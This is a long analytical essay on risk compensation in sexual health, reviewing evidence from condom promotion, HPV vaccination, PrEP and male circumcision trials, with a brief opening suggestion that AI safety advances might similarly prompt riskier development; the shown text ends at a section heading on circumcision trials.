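# Predicted risk compensation in sexual health: where it failed to appear, where it did appear, and what this implies for AI safety

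## What risk compensation predicts and how it can be tested

Risk compensation means taking more risks because one believes one is better protected. A common example is a driver who drives faster after putting on a seat belt. In sexual health, doctors, officials and religious groups have repeatedly predicted that people who have a new protection will take more partners or stop using condoms, cancelling some or all of the benefit. They have predicted this for condoms, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer), male circumcision (which lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman), and pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP, medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection). One can similarly predict that a discovery that makes artificial intelligence safer might lead developers to build or release more dangerous systems.

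The idea of risk compensation comes from economics and road safety. According to *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory*, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people who buy a product with added safety features may use it to pursue some other goal, so the gain in safety is smaller than engineers predicted. James Hedlund, surveying the debate for the journal *Injury Prevention*, wrote that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. HIV researchers often call this behavioural disinhibition.

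Risk compensation occurs only when people take more risks because a protection makes them feel safer. The psychologist Noel Brewer, in *Will HPV vaccination cause sexual disinhibition?*, calls perceived risk the "moving part" of the hypothesis and complains that none of the HIV studies he reviewed had measured it.

### Homeostasis and selection

Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people regulate risk somewhat as a thermostat regulates temperature. *Risk Compensation in HIV Prevention* adapts his model to HIV. In this model, people weigh the costs and benefits of risky and careful behaviour and settle on a level of risk they will accept, called the target set point. They compare this target with the risk they think they are running. A new protection lowers the perceived risk below the target, and they change their behaviour until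 the two match again. *An Innovative Approach to Surveying the Geometry of Visibility Triangles*, a paper on railway crossings, attributes to Wilde the claim that losses from accidents and lifestyle-dependent disease stay constant over time unless the target changes.

Homeostasis therefore predicts that behaviour will cancel the whole benefit. Risk compensation does not require this, since a person can take slightly more risk and still keep most of the benefit. Homeostasis is also hard to refute, because it allows the target to change and nobody observes the target directly, so a believer can always say that it moved. Eaton and Kalichman explain one null result by looking at how much protection reduces the drawbacks of risky behaviour. Post-exposure prophylaxis, a course of HIV drugs taken after a possible infection, did not lead to more risk-taking overall in a group whose members received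 a supply in advance. The pills are expensive and unpleasant and their protection is uncertain, so having them at hand reduces the drawbacks of risky sex only a little.

Selection, by contrast, is a difference between protected and unprotected people that existed before anyone took up the protection, so it involves no change in behaviour. The protected people may have been taking more risks than others or fewer. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) warn in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* that sex workers who take PrEP tend to run more risks to begin with, so a comparison of users with non-users will look like risk compensation even if PrEP changed nothing. Brewer and his colleagues found the reverse with a vaccine against Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection: the people who got vaccinated had been unusually careful beforehand. Over 18 months,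 their perceived risk dropped steeply after vaccination, but only one of five other precautions declined. They wore light-coloured clothes, which make ticks easy to spot, slightly less often. This brought them down to the level of everyone else, and the drop in perceived risk did not account for the change.

These differences can be large. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, cite PROUD, an English trial that gave men PrEP either immediately or after a year's wait. The men who were waiting caught HIV at a rate of 9.0 per 100 person-years, compared with a national estimate of 1.34 for men who have sex with men and attend sexual health clinics. Comparing the trial's volunteers with ordinary clinic patients would therefore have meant starting with a nearly sevenfold difference that PrEP did not cause.

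Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, suggest that some men seek circumcision because they dislike condoms or want more partners. If these men later take more sexual risks than uncircumcised men, researchers cannot tell from observation alone whether the operation prompted the change, which would be compensation, or the men would have acted that way anyway, which would be selection.

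### The warnings of 2000 and 2006

The concern about risk compensation came to HIV prevention from road safety. In 2000 Richens, Imrie and Copas published "Condoms and seat belts: the parallels and the lessons" in the *Lancet*, and Stephan Rössner summarised their argument the same year in the Swedish medical journal *Läkartidningen*. The best evidence that seat belts had reduced road deaths came from Britain, but it was hard to interpret, and in Sweden nobody could show that the 1975 belt law had caused the later changes in casualties. Some experts thought that drivers wearing seat belts drove faster and shifted the danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

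On this account, condom promotion might fall short in several ways. Advertising might reach mostly cautious people who were not spreading infection, in which case it would fail without anyone compensating. It might increase sexual activity among people who already use condoms, some of which break. Or it might convince a risk-prone group that condoms had solved the problem, so that they took many more partners. The three researchers calculated that a large enough rise in sexual activity could leave more disease than before. They were showing what could happen if activity rose that much, and they did not recommend giving up condoms or seat belts.

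Others stated the prediction less conditionally. *Condoms and Africa*, an opinion column in the Catholic newspaper The Boston Pilot, defended Pope Benedict XVI's remark that promoting condoms might worsen the epidemic. It quoted a *Lancet* article, without naming who wrote it, as saying that vigorous promotion could increase unprotected exposure if it encouraged more sexual activity. The columnist herself wrote that such campaigns "necessarily" spread a false sense of security.

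Two of the original authors, Richens and Imrie, later wrote *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Risk* (2003) with Weiss. They argued for measures against the conditions that surround unsafe sex, such as poverty and the subordinate position of women, partly because they expected such measures to cause less compensation than devices that make each act safer.

The warning became much more prominent after trial results showed that circumcision protects men against HIV. Soon afterwards, Cassell, Halperin and colleagues (2006) asked in *Risk compensation*, published in the *BMJ*, whether changes in behaviour would undo the gain. All four worked for the United States Agency for International Development, a large funder of HIV programmes. They asked the same question about PrEP, vaccines and microbicides (gels that people would apply before sex to block the virus), none of which had yet been shown to work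 against HIV. They worried most that news of a protection would spread faster than the protection itself, and that many people who had never received it might become less careful.

Their evidence was thin, and some of it could not separate compensation from selection. They cited studies that linked sunscreen to a higher risk of melanoma and attributed this to longer hours in the sun, but people who plan to lie in the sun are also more likely to buy sunscreen. They suggested that false confidence might help explain why condom promotion had done little against HIV in general populations, though it had clearly worked in epidemics driven by sex work. They also cited a *Los Angeles Times* report that 7% of uninfected men surveyed at gay pride events in four American cities had taken an HIV drug before risky behaviour. They did not oppose the new methods, but they wanted programmes to tell people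 plainly that the protection was partial, and to continue the campaigns encouraging people to have fewer partners, which they credited with Uganda's early success.

Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) object to the whole line of questioning in *Give PrEP a chance*, tying the fear of risk compensation to moral judgement and social control over sexual behaviour. They may well be right about where much of the fear comes from, but whether people compensate is still a factual question, and the answer matters to anyone forecasting infections.

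### How much extra risk it takes to cancel a benefit

Suppose a protection cuts the risk of each exposure by a fraction *e*, and exposure then rises by a fraction *b*. The new risk, as a multiple of the old, is

(1 − *e*)(1 + *b*).

Without any change in behaviour the reduction would have been *e*. With the change it is *e* − *b*(1 − *e*). Dividing the lost part by the expected part gives the offset, the share of the expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels:

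offset = *b*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

The benefit vanishes when the offset reaches 1, which happens at *b* = *e*/(1 − *e*).

If a protection cuts risk by 60%, roughly what circumcision offers, and exposure rises by 30%, the new risk is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 of the old one. Risk falls by 48% instead of 60%, so the extra exposure offsets one fifth of the benefit. Exposure would have to rise by 150% to cancel the benefit entirely. For a protection that cuts risk by 95%, it would have to rise by 1,900%, to twenty times its original level.

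| Cut in risk per exposure | Reduction left after a 30% rise in exposure | Offset | Break-even rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15.5% | 56% | 54% |
| 60% | 48% | 20% | 150% |
| 80% | 74% | 7.5% | 400% |
| 95% | 93.5% | 1.6% | 1,900% |

So how well the protection works matters at least as much as the behaviour. Eaton and Kalichman expected microbicides to be about 35% effective and thought that no single new technology would be more than 60% effective. Given those figures, their alarm about risk compensation was reasonable.

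The formulas hold for small risks. A person who faces a 1% chance of infection per act and has 100 acts a year has a 63% chance of infection over the year rather than 100%, because he can catch HIV only once. Cutting the risk per act by 60% lowers his yearly chance to 33%, a reduction of 48%. The error is minor at the infection rates seen in HIV research. Even among the men waiting for PrEP in PROUD, a 60% cut per exposure would reduce the yearly chance of infection by about 59%.

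"Exposure" has to include every risk factor that the protection itself doesn't change, such as the number of partners, how many of them carry the virus, and whether anyone uses a condom. Condoms need a separate calculation because the most common fear is substitution, in which people drop one protection after adopting another. Eaton and Kalichman put the protection from consistent condom use at 90%. A man who always used condoms and then stops therefore increases his exposure tenfold, or by 900%. His risk is then four times what it was if his new protection is 60% effective, and half what it was if it is 95% effective. A man who used condoms for only half of his acts raises his exposure by 82% when he stops, so even the 60% effective protection leaves his risk 27% lower than before.

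Overestimating a protection can itself increase risk. Suppose people behave exactly as Wilde supposed, and believe that a measure cuts their risk per exposure by 80% when it cuts it by only 60%. They will increase their exposure fivefold, expecting to return to their original risk, but their true risk will double. This is the best argument for the plain warnings that Cassell and colleagues wanted.

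Calculations for one person also leave out the effect of the belief spreading to others. According to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, which compares several epidemic models, compensation reduces the benefit of circumcision slightly if only circumcised men and their partners change their behaviour, and greatly if the whole adult population does. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models a similar contrast. Its simulated circumcision programme prevents 11,200 infections between 2012 and 2032, and each fall of ten percentage points in condom use among the newly circumcised men reduces that benefit by about a tenth. Many other men in the country have some traditional cut to the foreskin. If condom use falls by 10% among all men with any kind of cut, the programme leads to 4,120 more infections than having no programme,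 which means compensation offsets 137% of the original benefit.

The discussion so far concerns the target risk, the harm that the protection is meant to reduce. The same behaviour also carries unprotected risks, which the protection does not reduce. PrEP does not prevent gonorrhoea, so in the worked example the person's exposure to gonorrhoea rises by the full 30%, whether the protection against HIV is 60% or 95%. A claim about risk compensation therefore needs a separate test for each kind of harm, and the results can differ. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* describes how, as confidence in PrEP grew, fears of more HIV gave way to fears of other sexually transmitted infections (STIs) and of their resistance to drugs. The two harms are partly linked, since some STIs make HIV easier to pass on, by a factor of two to five in the figures that Eaton and Kalichman cite.

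### What each kind of study can show

Placebo-controlled trials, the most trusted design in medicine, are nearly useless for testing risk compensation. Participants do not know whether they receive the real treatment. PrEP researchers chose this design to keep sexual behaviour alike in the two arms, so that any difference in HIV infections would come from the drug. This lets the trials measure *e* well, but they cannot reveal *b*. Both arms hold the same beliefs about how safe they are, so if people take more risks because they feel protected, they do so equally in both. Dunn and Glidden call this a "frequently unappreciated point" and quote the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, which stated that placebo-controlled trials before licensing cannot assess the effect of PrEP on behaviour.

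Following the same participants over time does not solve the problem, because trial staff hand out condoms and counselling, which reduce risk. Some people may also join just after an especially risky period, as Dunn and Glidden suggest, and would have taken fewer risks afterwards anyway. Most HIV prevention trials have no group that receives no product at all, so investigators cannot isolate the effect of taking part, a limitation that *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women* points out. Investigators can ask participants to guess which arm they are in and compare them by their guesses, as in the iPrEx trial of PrEP, but those guesses are not randomly assigned.

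An open-label trial, in which participants know what they receive, tests for risk compensation much better if it randomizes who gets the protection first. PROUD did this, as did Toh and colleagues' trial in Dakar, Senegal. They randomly assigned 300 sex workers to immediate referral for PrEP and 200 to later referral, then interviewed both groups three to eight months after the first referrals. In such trials, the groups start out alike, then differ in both the protection they have and the protection they believe they have. *Risk compensation and STI incidence in PrEP programmes* reports no change in condom use or STIs in placebo-controlled studies, but more condomless sex and more STIs in some open-label ones.

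Participants must also know what the protection does, because they cannot respond to a benefit they have not heard of. In the Temprano trial of early HIV treatment in Côte d'Ivoire, risky behaviour did not rise, but *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports that for much of the trial the staff had not told participants that treatment makes them less likely to infect others.

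A sharp eligibility cut-off can substitute for a randomised trial when nobody has run one. If a school programme offers a vaccine to girls born on or after 1 January of a given year, researchers can compare girls born just before that date with girls born just after it, because the two groups are unlikely to differ much in other ways. A study of HPV vaccination in Ontario used such a cut-off. The comparison is weaker when uptake rises less at the cut-off. If uptake rises by only 50 percentage points, the difference between the groups will be about half the effect on a vaccinated girl.

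The number of HIV infections in an open-label trial reflects the combined effects of the drug, people's behaviour and how many pills they take. A health ministry needs this figure, but if the benefit is smaller than in a placebo trial, the cause may be missed pills rather than extra partners.

### Measuring behaviour, and reading a null result

Most studies ask people about their sexual behaviour, and people don't always answer accurately. If both groups exaggerate their condom use equally, the comparison between them remains roughly valid. It becomes biased if the protected group exaggerates more because it sees more counsellors. Toh and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment. Each woman counted how many statements on a list were true of her, without saying which. Only some lists included a statement about condom use, so the difference between the average counts gave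 an estimate of the share of women who used condoms, without any interviewer learning an individual's answer.

Laboratory diagnoses of gonorrhoea or chlamydia do not rely on people reporting their behaviour honestly, but the number of diagnoses depends on how often people are tested, and people on PrEP often get more frequent check-ups. In PROUD, the PrEP group had slightly more STI diagnoses, but the evidence of a difference disappeared once the investigators adjusted for the number of screens. Infection with herpes simplex virus type 2 is a useful marker because it is lifelong, so a blood test can detect it long after a person acquires it. *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour* describes how the PopART trial, which randomised whole communities to universal HIV testing and treatment, used this marker alongside questionnaires. Randomising communities also makes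 it possible to detect changes among people who never received the intervention themselves.

Whether a finding of "no evidence of risk compensation" is reassuring depends on its confidence interval and on how effective the protection is. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that the data do not rule out. Suppose a study finds no change in exposure, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 60% rise. If the protection is 60% effective, a 60% rise would offset 40% of its benefit, so the study has not excluded a serious loss. If the protection is 95% effective, the same rise would offset only about 3%, and the result is reassuring about HIV. In either case, the result is not reassuring about gonorrhoea, because a 60% rise in exposure remains possible.

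The Dakar trial shows how a sound design can lose statistical power. Toh and colleagues found no sign that PrEP made the women's behaviour riskier. They had planned to detect a difference of 13.1 percentage points in condom use between the groups, assuming that about four in five eligible women would take up PrEP and only a tenth would drop out. But they could analyse only 308 of the 500 women, and referral raised PrEP use by just 34.5 points. To produce a 13.1-point difference between the groups, condom use would have had to fall by about 38 points among the women who started PrEP because of the referral, and the smaller sample meant that only a still larger fall could be reliably detected. Toh and colleagues list low power among the main limitations.

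A null result can also stop holding once people learn that a protection works. Dunn and Glidden note that compensation depends on how effective people think a protection is, and participants in the early PrEP trials could not have known how well the drug worked. Toh and colleagues observe that risk compensation seems more evident in the more recent studies, mostly of men who have sex with men, as we would expect if people had since learned that the drug was effective.

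## HPV vaccination and the sexual behaviour of girls

Health authorities began licensing HPV vaccines in 2006. The vaccines work poorly in people who already carry the virus, so programmes try to vaccinate girls, often at 12 or 13, before they start having sex. The vaccines do not protect against pregnancy, HIV or chlamydia.

Opponents of HPV vaccination had two worries. One was risk compensation, in which a vaccinated girl might feel safe from STIs in general and take more partners or stop using condoms. The other was that adults would appear to be permitting sex. *Tempest in a teapot*, a research review by Kasting, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), cites Roman Catholic bishops in Canada who discouraged vaccination because a school programme "sends a message that early sexual intercourse is allowed". A girl could respond to that message without feeling any safer, so her response would not be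 risk compensation. Studies of behaviour after vaccination would detect either effect.

According to Kasting and colleagues, between 16% and 26% of parents in several surveys said that vaccination might lead their child into riskier sex, but only 3–6% gave this as a reason for refusing the vaccine. In *Human Papillomavirus Perceptions, Vaccine Uptake, and Sexual Risk Factors in Students*, Jensen, Wendt and colleagues (2024) asked unvaccinated students at the University of Iowa why they had not had the vaccine. The most common answer was their parents' preference, at 22%, and no student mentioned a concern that the vaccine would promote sexual activity. Some of those parents may have had that concern without telling their children.

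### The Ontario cohort

The best test of the prediction comes from Ontario, which changed its policy on a fixed date. In September 2007 the province began offering three free doses to every girl in grade 8, mostly through clinics in schools. Girls already past grade 8 could still buy the vaccine for about $400.

*Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2014) uses health records for 260,493 girls born between 1992 and 1995. The 131,781 girls born in 1992 or 1993 reached grade 8 before the vaccination programme began, and the 128,712 born in 1994 or 1995 were eligible for it. Of the eligible girls, 51% received all three doses in grades 8 and 9, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

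This way of using an eligibility cut-off in place of a randomised trial is called regression discontinuity. Researchers look for a jump in the outcome at the cut-off. A rise or fall in teenage pregnancy unrelated to the vaccine should continue smoothly past the cut-off of 1 January 1994, but the share of vaccinated girls jumps there from almost none to about half. If vaccination changes behaviour, the outcome should jump too.

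Smith and colleagues used doctors' and hospital records to count the girls who became pregnant or had an STI other than HPV between September of grade 10 and March of grade 12. They found 15,441, or 5.9% of the cohort. Of these, 10,187 became pregnant and 6,259 had an STI, including some who had both.

Among girls born in 1992, 6.3% had one of these outcomes, and the figure fell with each later birth year to 5.3% for 1995. Overall, eligible girls had 6.5 fewer cases per 1,000 than ineligible girls, but the discontinuity analysis put the effect of eligibility at only 0.25 fewer cases per 1,000. A simple before-and-after comparison, which ignores the underlying trend, would have suggested that the programme made girls more careful.

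The table gives relative risks, meaning the risk with vaccination (or eligibility) divided by the risk without it. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of vaccination (95% interval) | Effect of eligibility (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or STI | 0.96 (0.81–1.14) | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) |
| Pregnancy | 0.99 (0.79–1.23) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |
| STI | 0.81 (0.62–1.05) | 0.92 (0.83–1.03) |

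The eligibility column gives the programme's effect on a whole year group, including the girls who declined the vaccine. Only about half accepted it, so Smith and colleagues scaled up this effect to estimate the effect of the vaccine itself, shown in the other column. The scaling also made the intervals much wider.

For the combined outcome, the data rule out a rise of more than 14% among vaccinated girls, or about 9.5 extra cases per 1,000. For the whole year group, they rule out a rise of more than 6%, or about 3.9 extra cases per 1,000. A 10% rise among vaccinated girls remains possible. Smith and colleagues report strong evidence that the vaccine has no significant effect on these outcomes, but "strong evidence against a large effect" would be more accurate.

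Even the 14% limit is probably a little too low, because doctors probably recorded some cases of genital warts under "other venereal diseases". HPV causes warts and the vaccine prevents them, so a fall in warts could hide a rise in chlamydia or gonorrhoea. Smith and colleagues suspect that this explains the low figures for STIs, and they regard pregnancy as the more valid indicator. The estimate for pregnancy is almost exactly 1, but the interval allows for a rise of up to 23%.

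Girls born between January and March had more pregnancies and infections than girls born later in the same year. Because the cut-off falls between December and January, comparing only girls born just before and just after it would have set a low-risk group against a high-risk one. Smith (2014), in *The Impact of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination on Adolescent Health Outcomes*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, describes this as an unexpected effect that could have distorted the results. The team therefore adjusted for the quarter of birth and used all four birth years, giving double weight to 1993 and 1994. This was sensible, but it makes the analysis depend less on comparing girls born days apart and more on the assumption that the trend across years was smooth.

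Smith's thesis also uses the method to estimate the vaccine's effect on cervical dysplasia, the abnormal cell growth that can precede cancer, in the same girls. Vaccination cut the risk by 44% (relative risk 0.56, interval 0.36–0.87), so the method was able to detect a large effect in this cohort. The 44% also includes the consequences of any change in behaviour, so vaccination reduced the girls' overall risk of dysplasia even if it led them to take more sexual risks.

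The follow-up stopped when the girls were about 17, so the study does not cover their behaviour at university or in their first jobs. It also has no direct data on partners or condom use. A girl who takes the contraceptive pill could have more partners without becoming pregnant, and she might catch an infection that no doctor diagnoses. Such missed cases should be about equally common on both sides of the cut-off, so they make the absolute numbers too low but should have little effect on the relative risks.

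Regression discontinuity also cannot detect a change that affects everyone. If the bishops were right that a school programme leads teenagers in general to think early sex is acceptable, the behaviour of girls born in 1993 would have changed along with that of the younger girls, and no jump would have appeared. Pregnancies fell steadily across the four birth years, which does not look like a general loosening of restraint, although many other things could have caused the fall.

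### Why surveys disagree

Much of the remaining research compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people at a single point in time, and the results conflict. Jensen and colleagues emailed 28,095 Iowa students, of whom 4.9% answered. Vaccinated students reported a median of two sexual partners and first sex at 17, compared with one partner and first sex at 18 among unvaccinated students. This difference appears to match what opponents of the vaccine predicted.

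In Japan, by contrast, two studies found more sexual activity among unvaccinated women. Kudo, Sekine and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of human papillomavirus vaccine against cervical precancer in Japan*, questioned women aged 20 to 26 who were attending cervical screening in Niigata Prefecture. Of the vaccinated women, 7.4% reported ten or more past partners, compared with 14.3% of the unvaccinated. *Internet Survey of Awareness and Behavior Related to HPV Vaccination in Japan* covered 828 women aged 16 to 20, and only 0.5% of respondents said that vaccination had changed their awareness about sexual activity.

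Age could explain much of the gap in Niigata. The median age was 21 for vaccinated women and 24 for unvaccinated women, because most of the cities in the study had started subsidising the vaccine with girls born in 1994. The unvaccinated women had therefore typically had more years to meet partners. Kudo and colleagues asked about partners to adjust their estimate of how well the vaccine works, not to test for risk compensation.

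In Iowa, the vaccinated students were more often female, used health care more, and were more likely to have had influenza and COVID-19 vaccines. Contact with doctors could matter, since Kasting and colleagues cite research showing that doctors recommend the HPV vaccine more strongly to patients they believe are sexually active. Some students may also have asked for the vaccine because they had started having sex, but this cannot be the main explanation, because 78% of the vaccinated students who had had sex received the vaccine first.

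Selection can also make vaccinated people look more careful, as it did with the Lyme disease vaccine. In a large survey of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish women, summarised by Kasting and colleagues, women who had sought vaccination outside an organised programme had 44% lower odds than unvaccinated women of having had four or more partners before 18. The direction of the gap depends on how people in a particular place come to receive the vaccine, so neither this result nor the opposite one from Iowa shows that vaccination changed sexual behaviour.

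Comparing a population before and after a vaccine programme removes this selection, but it mixes any effect of the vaccine with the effects of everything else that changed over the same years. *Direct, indirect and total effectiveness of bivalent HPV vaccine in women* compares young women in Galicia, in north-western Spain, in 2008–10 and 2014–17. The share who had first had sex by 16 rose from 36.9% to 57.5%, and the share with three or more lifetime partners rose from 47.2% to 57.8%. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) in young women in Britain* compares two rounds of a national survey. Among sexually experienced women aged 18 to 20, the share who had had sex before 16 rose from 29.2% to 38.8%, but there was little evidence of a change in the share with five or more partners. In Ontario, as we have seen, teenage pregnancy fell. Without an unvaccinated comparison group from the same years, we cannot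 tell from these changes how the vaccine affected behaviour.

### Following girls over time

Longitudinal studies, which observe the same people repeatedly, can in principle separate a change in behaviour from a difference that was already there, provided they have enough cases. A study published in 2012 by Bednarczyk and colleagues used medical records to compare 493 vaccinated and 905 unvaccinated American girls. The rate of chlamydia in the vaccinated group was 0.68 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 7.71, according to the table in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025). The data are therefore compatible with a rate 94% lower among vaccinated girls and with one nearly eight times as high. An interval that wide implies that the researchers had only a handful of cases.

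Bednarczyk and colleagues also used a broader measure that combined pregnancy and STIs with testing and counselling. On this measure, the vaccinated girls had 1.29 times the rate of the unvaccinated girls, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.80. Smith and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite the study as evidence that vaccination and risky behaviour are unrelated, although the estimate suggests more risk. The measure is also weak because a girl who asks a doctor for contraceptive advice or an STI test may be unusually careful.

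Jena and colleagues (2015) had far more data, from American insurance claims. They used difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in STI rates among vaccinated girls with the change among unvaccinated girls. If vaccinated girls already had more infections before vaccination, only a widening of that gap counts as evidence of compensation. Kasting and colleagues report that the change over the year after vaccination was similar in the two groups, at ages 12 to 14 and at ages 15 to 18.

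The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the vaccine. This could fail if some girls get vaccinated just as they begin to have sex, since their infections would rise anyway. But that would make it look as if the vaccine had caused risk compensation, and Jena and colleagues found none. The greater limitation is that a year is a short time, especially for the younger girls, few of whom would be having sex by the end of it.

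Donken, Tami and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, sent questionnaires every six months to girls who had been eligible for a catch-up vaccination campaign in 2009. At the start, when the girls were 16 or 17, 56% of the vaccinated and 52% of the unvaccinated had had sex. Two years later the figures were 80% and 71%. The gap had widened, as would be expected from risk compensation, but the confidence interval for the change just reached zero.

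Other behaviour in the same study fits the prediction less well. Among the girls who were having sex, those who were vaccinated had an average of about 0.26 fewer lifetime partners. The vaccinated girls were less likely to always use condoms with a steady boyfriend, but this difference did not grow significantly over the two years. Both groups used condoms equally consistently with casual partners.

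Donken and colleagues conclude that vaccination probably did not influence behaviour. They may be right, but the study cannot establish this. The first questionnaire was sent more than a year after the campaign began, so nobody knows how the two groups compared before vaccination. The vaccinated girls were also more likely to drink alcohol, use contraception and live in towns, all of which might be associated with becoming sexually active earlier. Only 15% of the girls invited took part, and almost half of those had dropped out by the last round.

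*Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, a five-year follow-up in Uganda, also reports an isolated difference between the groups. Vaccinated young women had first had sex at an average age of 15.5, compared with 16.1 for the unvaccinated. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of recent or lifetime partners or in condom use. When the researchers instead grouped the women by whether they had first had sex before 16, the difference in age at first sex was no longer statistically significant. One significant result among so many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

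These comparisons did not measure whether the girls felt safer, but Mayhew and colleagues (2014) did. They followed vaccinated girls and young women aged 16 to 21, some of whom wrongly believed that the vaccine had lowered their risk of other STIs. If the theory is right, this belief should have made them less careful. But according to Kasting and colleagues' summary, those who held it were less likely to start having sex in the next six months, with odds 0.13 times those of the others (interval 0.03 to 0.69). The mistaken belief did not lead to less condom use either.

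The finding is some evidence against the fear that confusion about what the vaccine covers will lead girls to take sexual risks, since some girls had this confusion and the predicted behaviour did not follow. It does not show that false confidence delays sex, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and a girl who has no plans to have sex may reasonably say that her risk of chlamydia is low. The interval is also wide.

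### What the reviews add

Kasting and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2015 and found 20 that compared behaviour, infections or pregnancies after vaccination. They concluded that none showed riskier behaviour as a result of the vaccine. Two of the reviewers scored each study's quality from 1 to 10, and the average scores ranged from 1.8 to 9.0, with a mean of 6.2. Twelve studies were cross-sectional, and four had no unvaccinated comparison group.

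The review is less even-handed than its conclusion suggests. Some of the cross-sectional studies found more sexual activity among the vaccinated, and in one, vaccinated women were more likely to have had a one-night stand. Kasting and colleagues reasonably explain that many of these women were sexually active before vaccination. But in the abstract they present findings in the other direction, such as more condom use among the vaccinated, as further reassurance for parents, although selection could produce those findings just as easily. Three of the five reviewers declared links to Merck, which makes one of the vaccines.

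The 20 studies cover 521,879 participants in total, but half of these are the girls in Ontario, so the studies should not be counted as 20 independent confirmations. Combining small null results from badly matched groups does little to strengthen the case, because it can make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

The newer review by Henschke and colleagues comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It mainly examines the vaccine's effect on disease, but the team also searched social media for harms that worried the public. Promiscuity was one of them, so they included sexual activity in their list of possible adverse effects, alongside conditions such as paralysis and infertility. They found six relevant studies: three cohort studies with 1,968 participants in total, two cross-sectional studies with 209,586, and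 the Ontario study. All six reported no association between vaccination and STIs.

Henschke and colleagues conclude that vaccination "likely does not increase sexual activity" and rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate, the second-highest of four grades. They lowered the rating by one grade because the cohort studies were at serious or critical risk of bias, mainly from residual confounding, meaning differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated girls that remain after statistical adjustment. Moderate seems a fair grade, but much more because of the Ontario study than because of the number of studies.

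We can use the same review to estimate how much compensation could reduce the vaccine's protection against cervical cancer. Girls vaccinated by the age of 16 had an 80% lower risk of the disease (relative risk 0.20, interval 0.09–0.44). Like the fall in dysplasia in Ontario, this figure already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. Suppose that vaccinated girls increased their exposure by 23%, the largest rise in pregnancy consistent with the Ontario data, and that cancer risk rises in proportion. Without the extra exposure, their relative risk would have been 0.20/1.23, or about 0.16, so the vaccine would have prevented 84% of cancers instead of 80%. The extra exposure would therefore have offset between 4% and 5% of the vaccine's benefit.

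The vaccine does nothing to offset an increase in risks it doesn't protect against, such as pregnancy, and a 23% rise in teenage pregnancy would be a serious harm. Nothing in the Ontario results suggests that such a rise happened, but for parents who worry mainly about pregnancy, the interval for pregnancy matters more than the figures for cancer.

### Boys, and adults who choose the vaccine

Almost all the evidence concerns girls. All 20 studies in the review by Kasting and colleagues, and all six in the Cochrane analysis of sexual activity, had only female participants. Countries have increasingly extended vaccination to boys, who might respond differently, if only because they cannot become pregnant or get cervical cancer, which features most in publicity for the vaccine.

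There is also little evidence about adults who decide for themselves. A 12-year-old usually receives the vaccine because her school and parents arranged it, whereas an adult who asks for it has probably thought about their sexual risks and may be planning sexual activity. Kasting and colleagues include one study of high-risk adults, female sex workers in Peru. After vaccination, the women had sex with new clients less often, and their condom use with clients did not change. The study compared their behaviour before and after vaccination, so it cannot show what they would have done without the vaccine.

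Researchers have mostly had to ask men who have sex with men about their intentions. In *The Potential Risk Compensation after Receiving HPV Vaccination*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 948 such men in south-west China, where the national programme does not cover males. They asked how the men's condom use would change if they had received the vaccine, and 14.1% said they would be likely or very likely to use condoms less. Men who thought sex without condoms carried less risk of HPV were more likely to say this, as the theory of risk compensation predicts.

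The men's answers about an imagined vaccination are weak evidence of what they would do after a real one, because people often fail to do what they intend and some may not admit to a plan that sounds irresponsible. Cao and colleagues recruited the men through community organisations and personal contacts, so the percentage may not hold for other men. Only 48.5% had used a condom every time they had anal sex with a man in the previous six months, so many had limited room to reduce their condom use. The answers do suggest that men distinguish between forms of protection. Cao and colleagues cite other surveys of men who have sex with men in which 15.9% expected to compensate after circumcision and 34.6% after a vaccine against HIV.

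## Male circumcision for HIV prevention in Africa

Circumcision removes the foreskin, whose inner surface is rich in the cells that HIV infects, and gives men partial but permanent protection against the virus. It is a more direct test of risk compensation than the HPV vaccine, because a man who agrees to surgery to avoid HIV has probably thought about how safe it will make him, while a girl vaccinated at school may hardly think about the vaccine afterwards.

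The prediction of risk compensation was serious because circumcision gives only partial protection. As the earlier calculation showed, a man who had always used condoms and stopped after being circumcised could end up at greater risk than before. Because circumcision is permanent, he can't forget it as he might forget to take a pill, but if he overestimates its protection, he may do so for decades.

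### The trials at Orange Farm, Kisumu and Rakai

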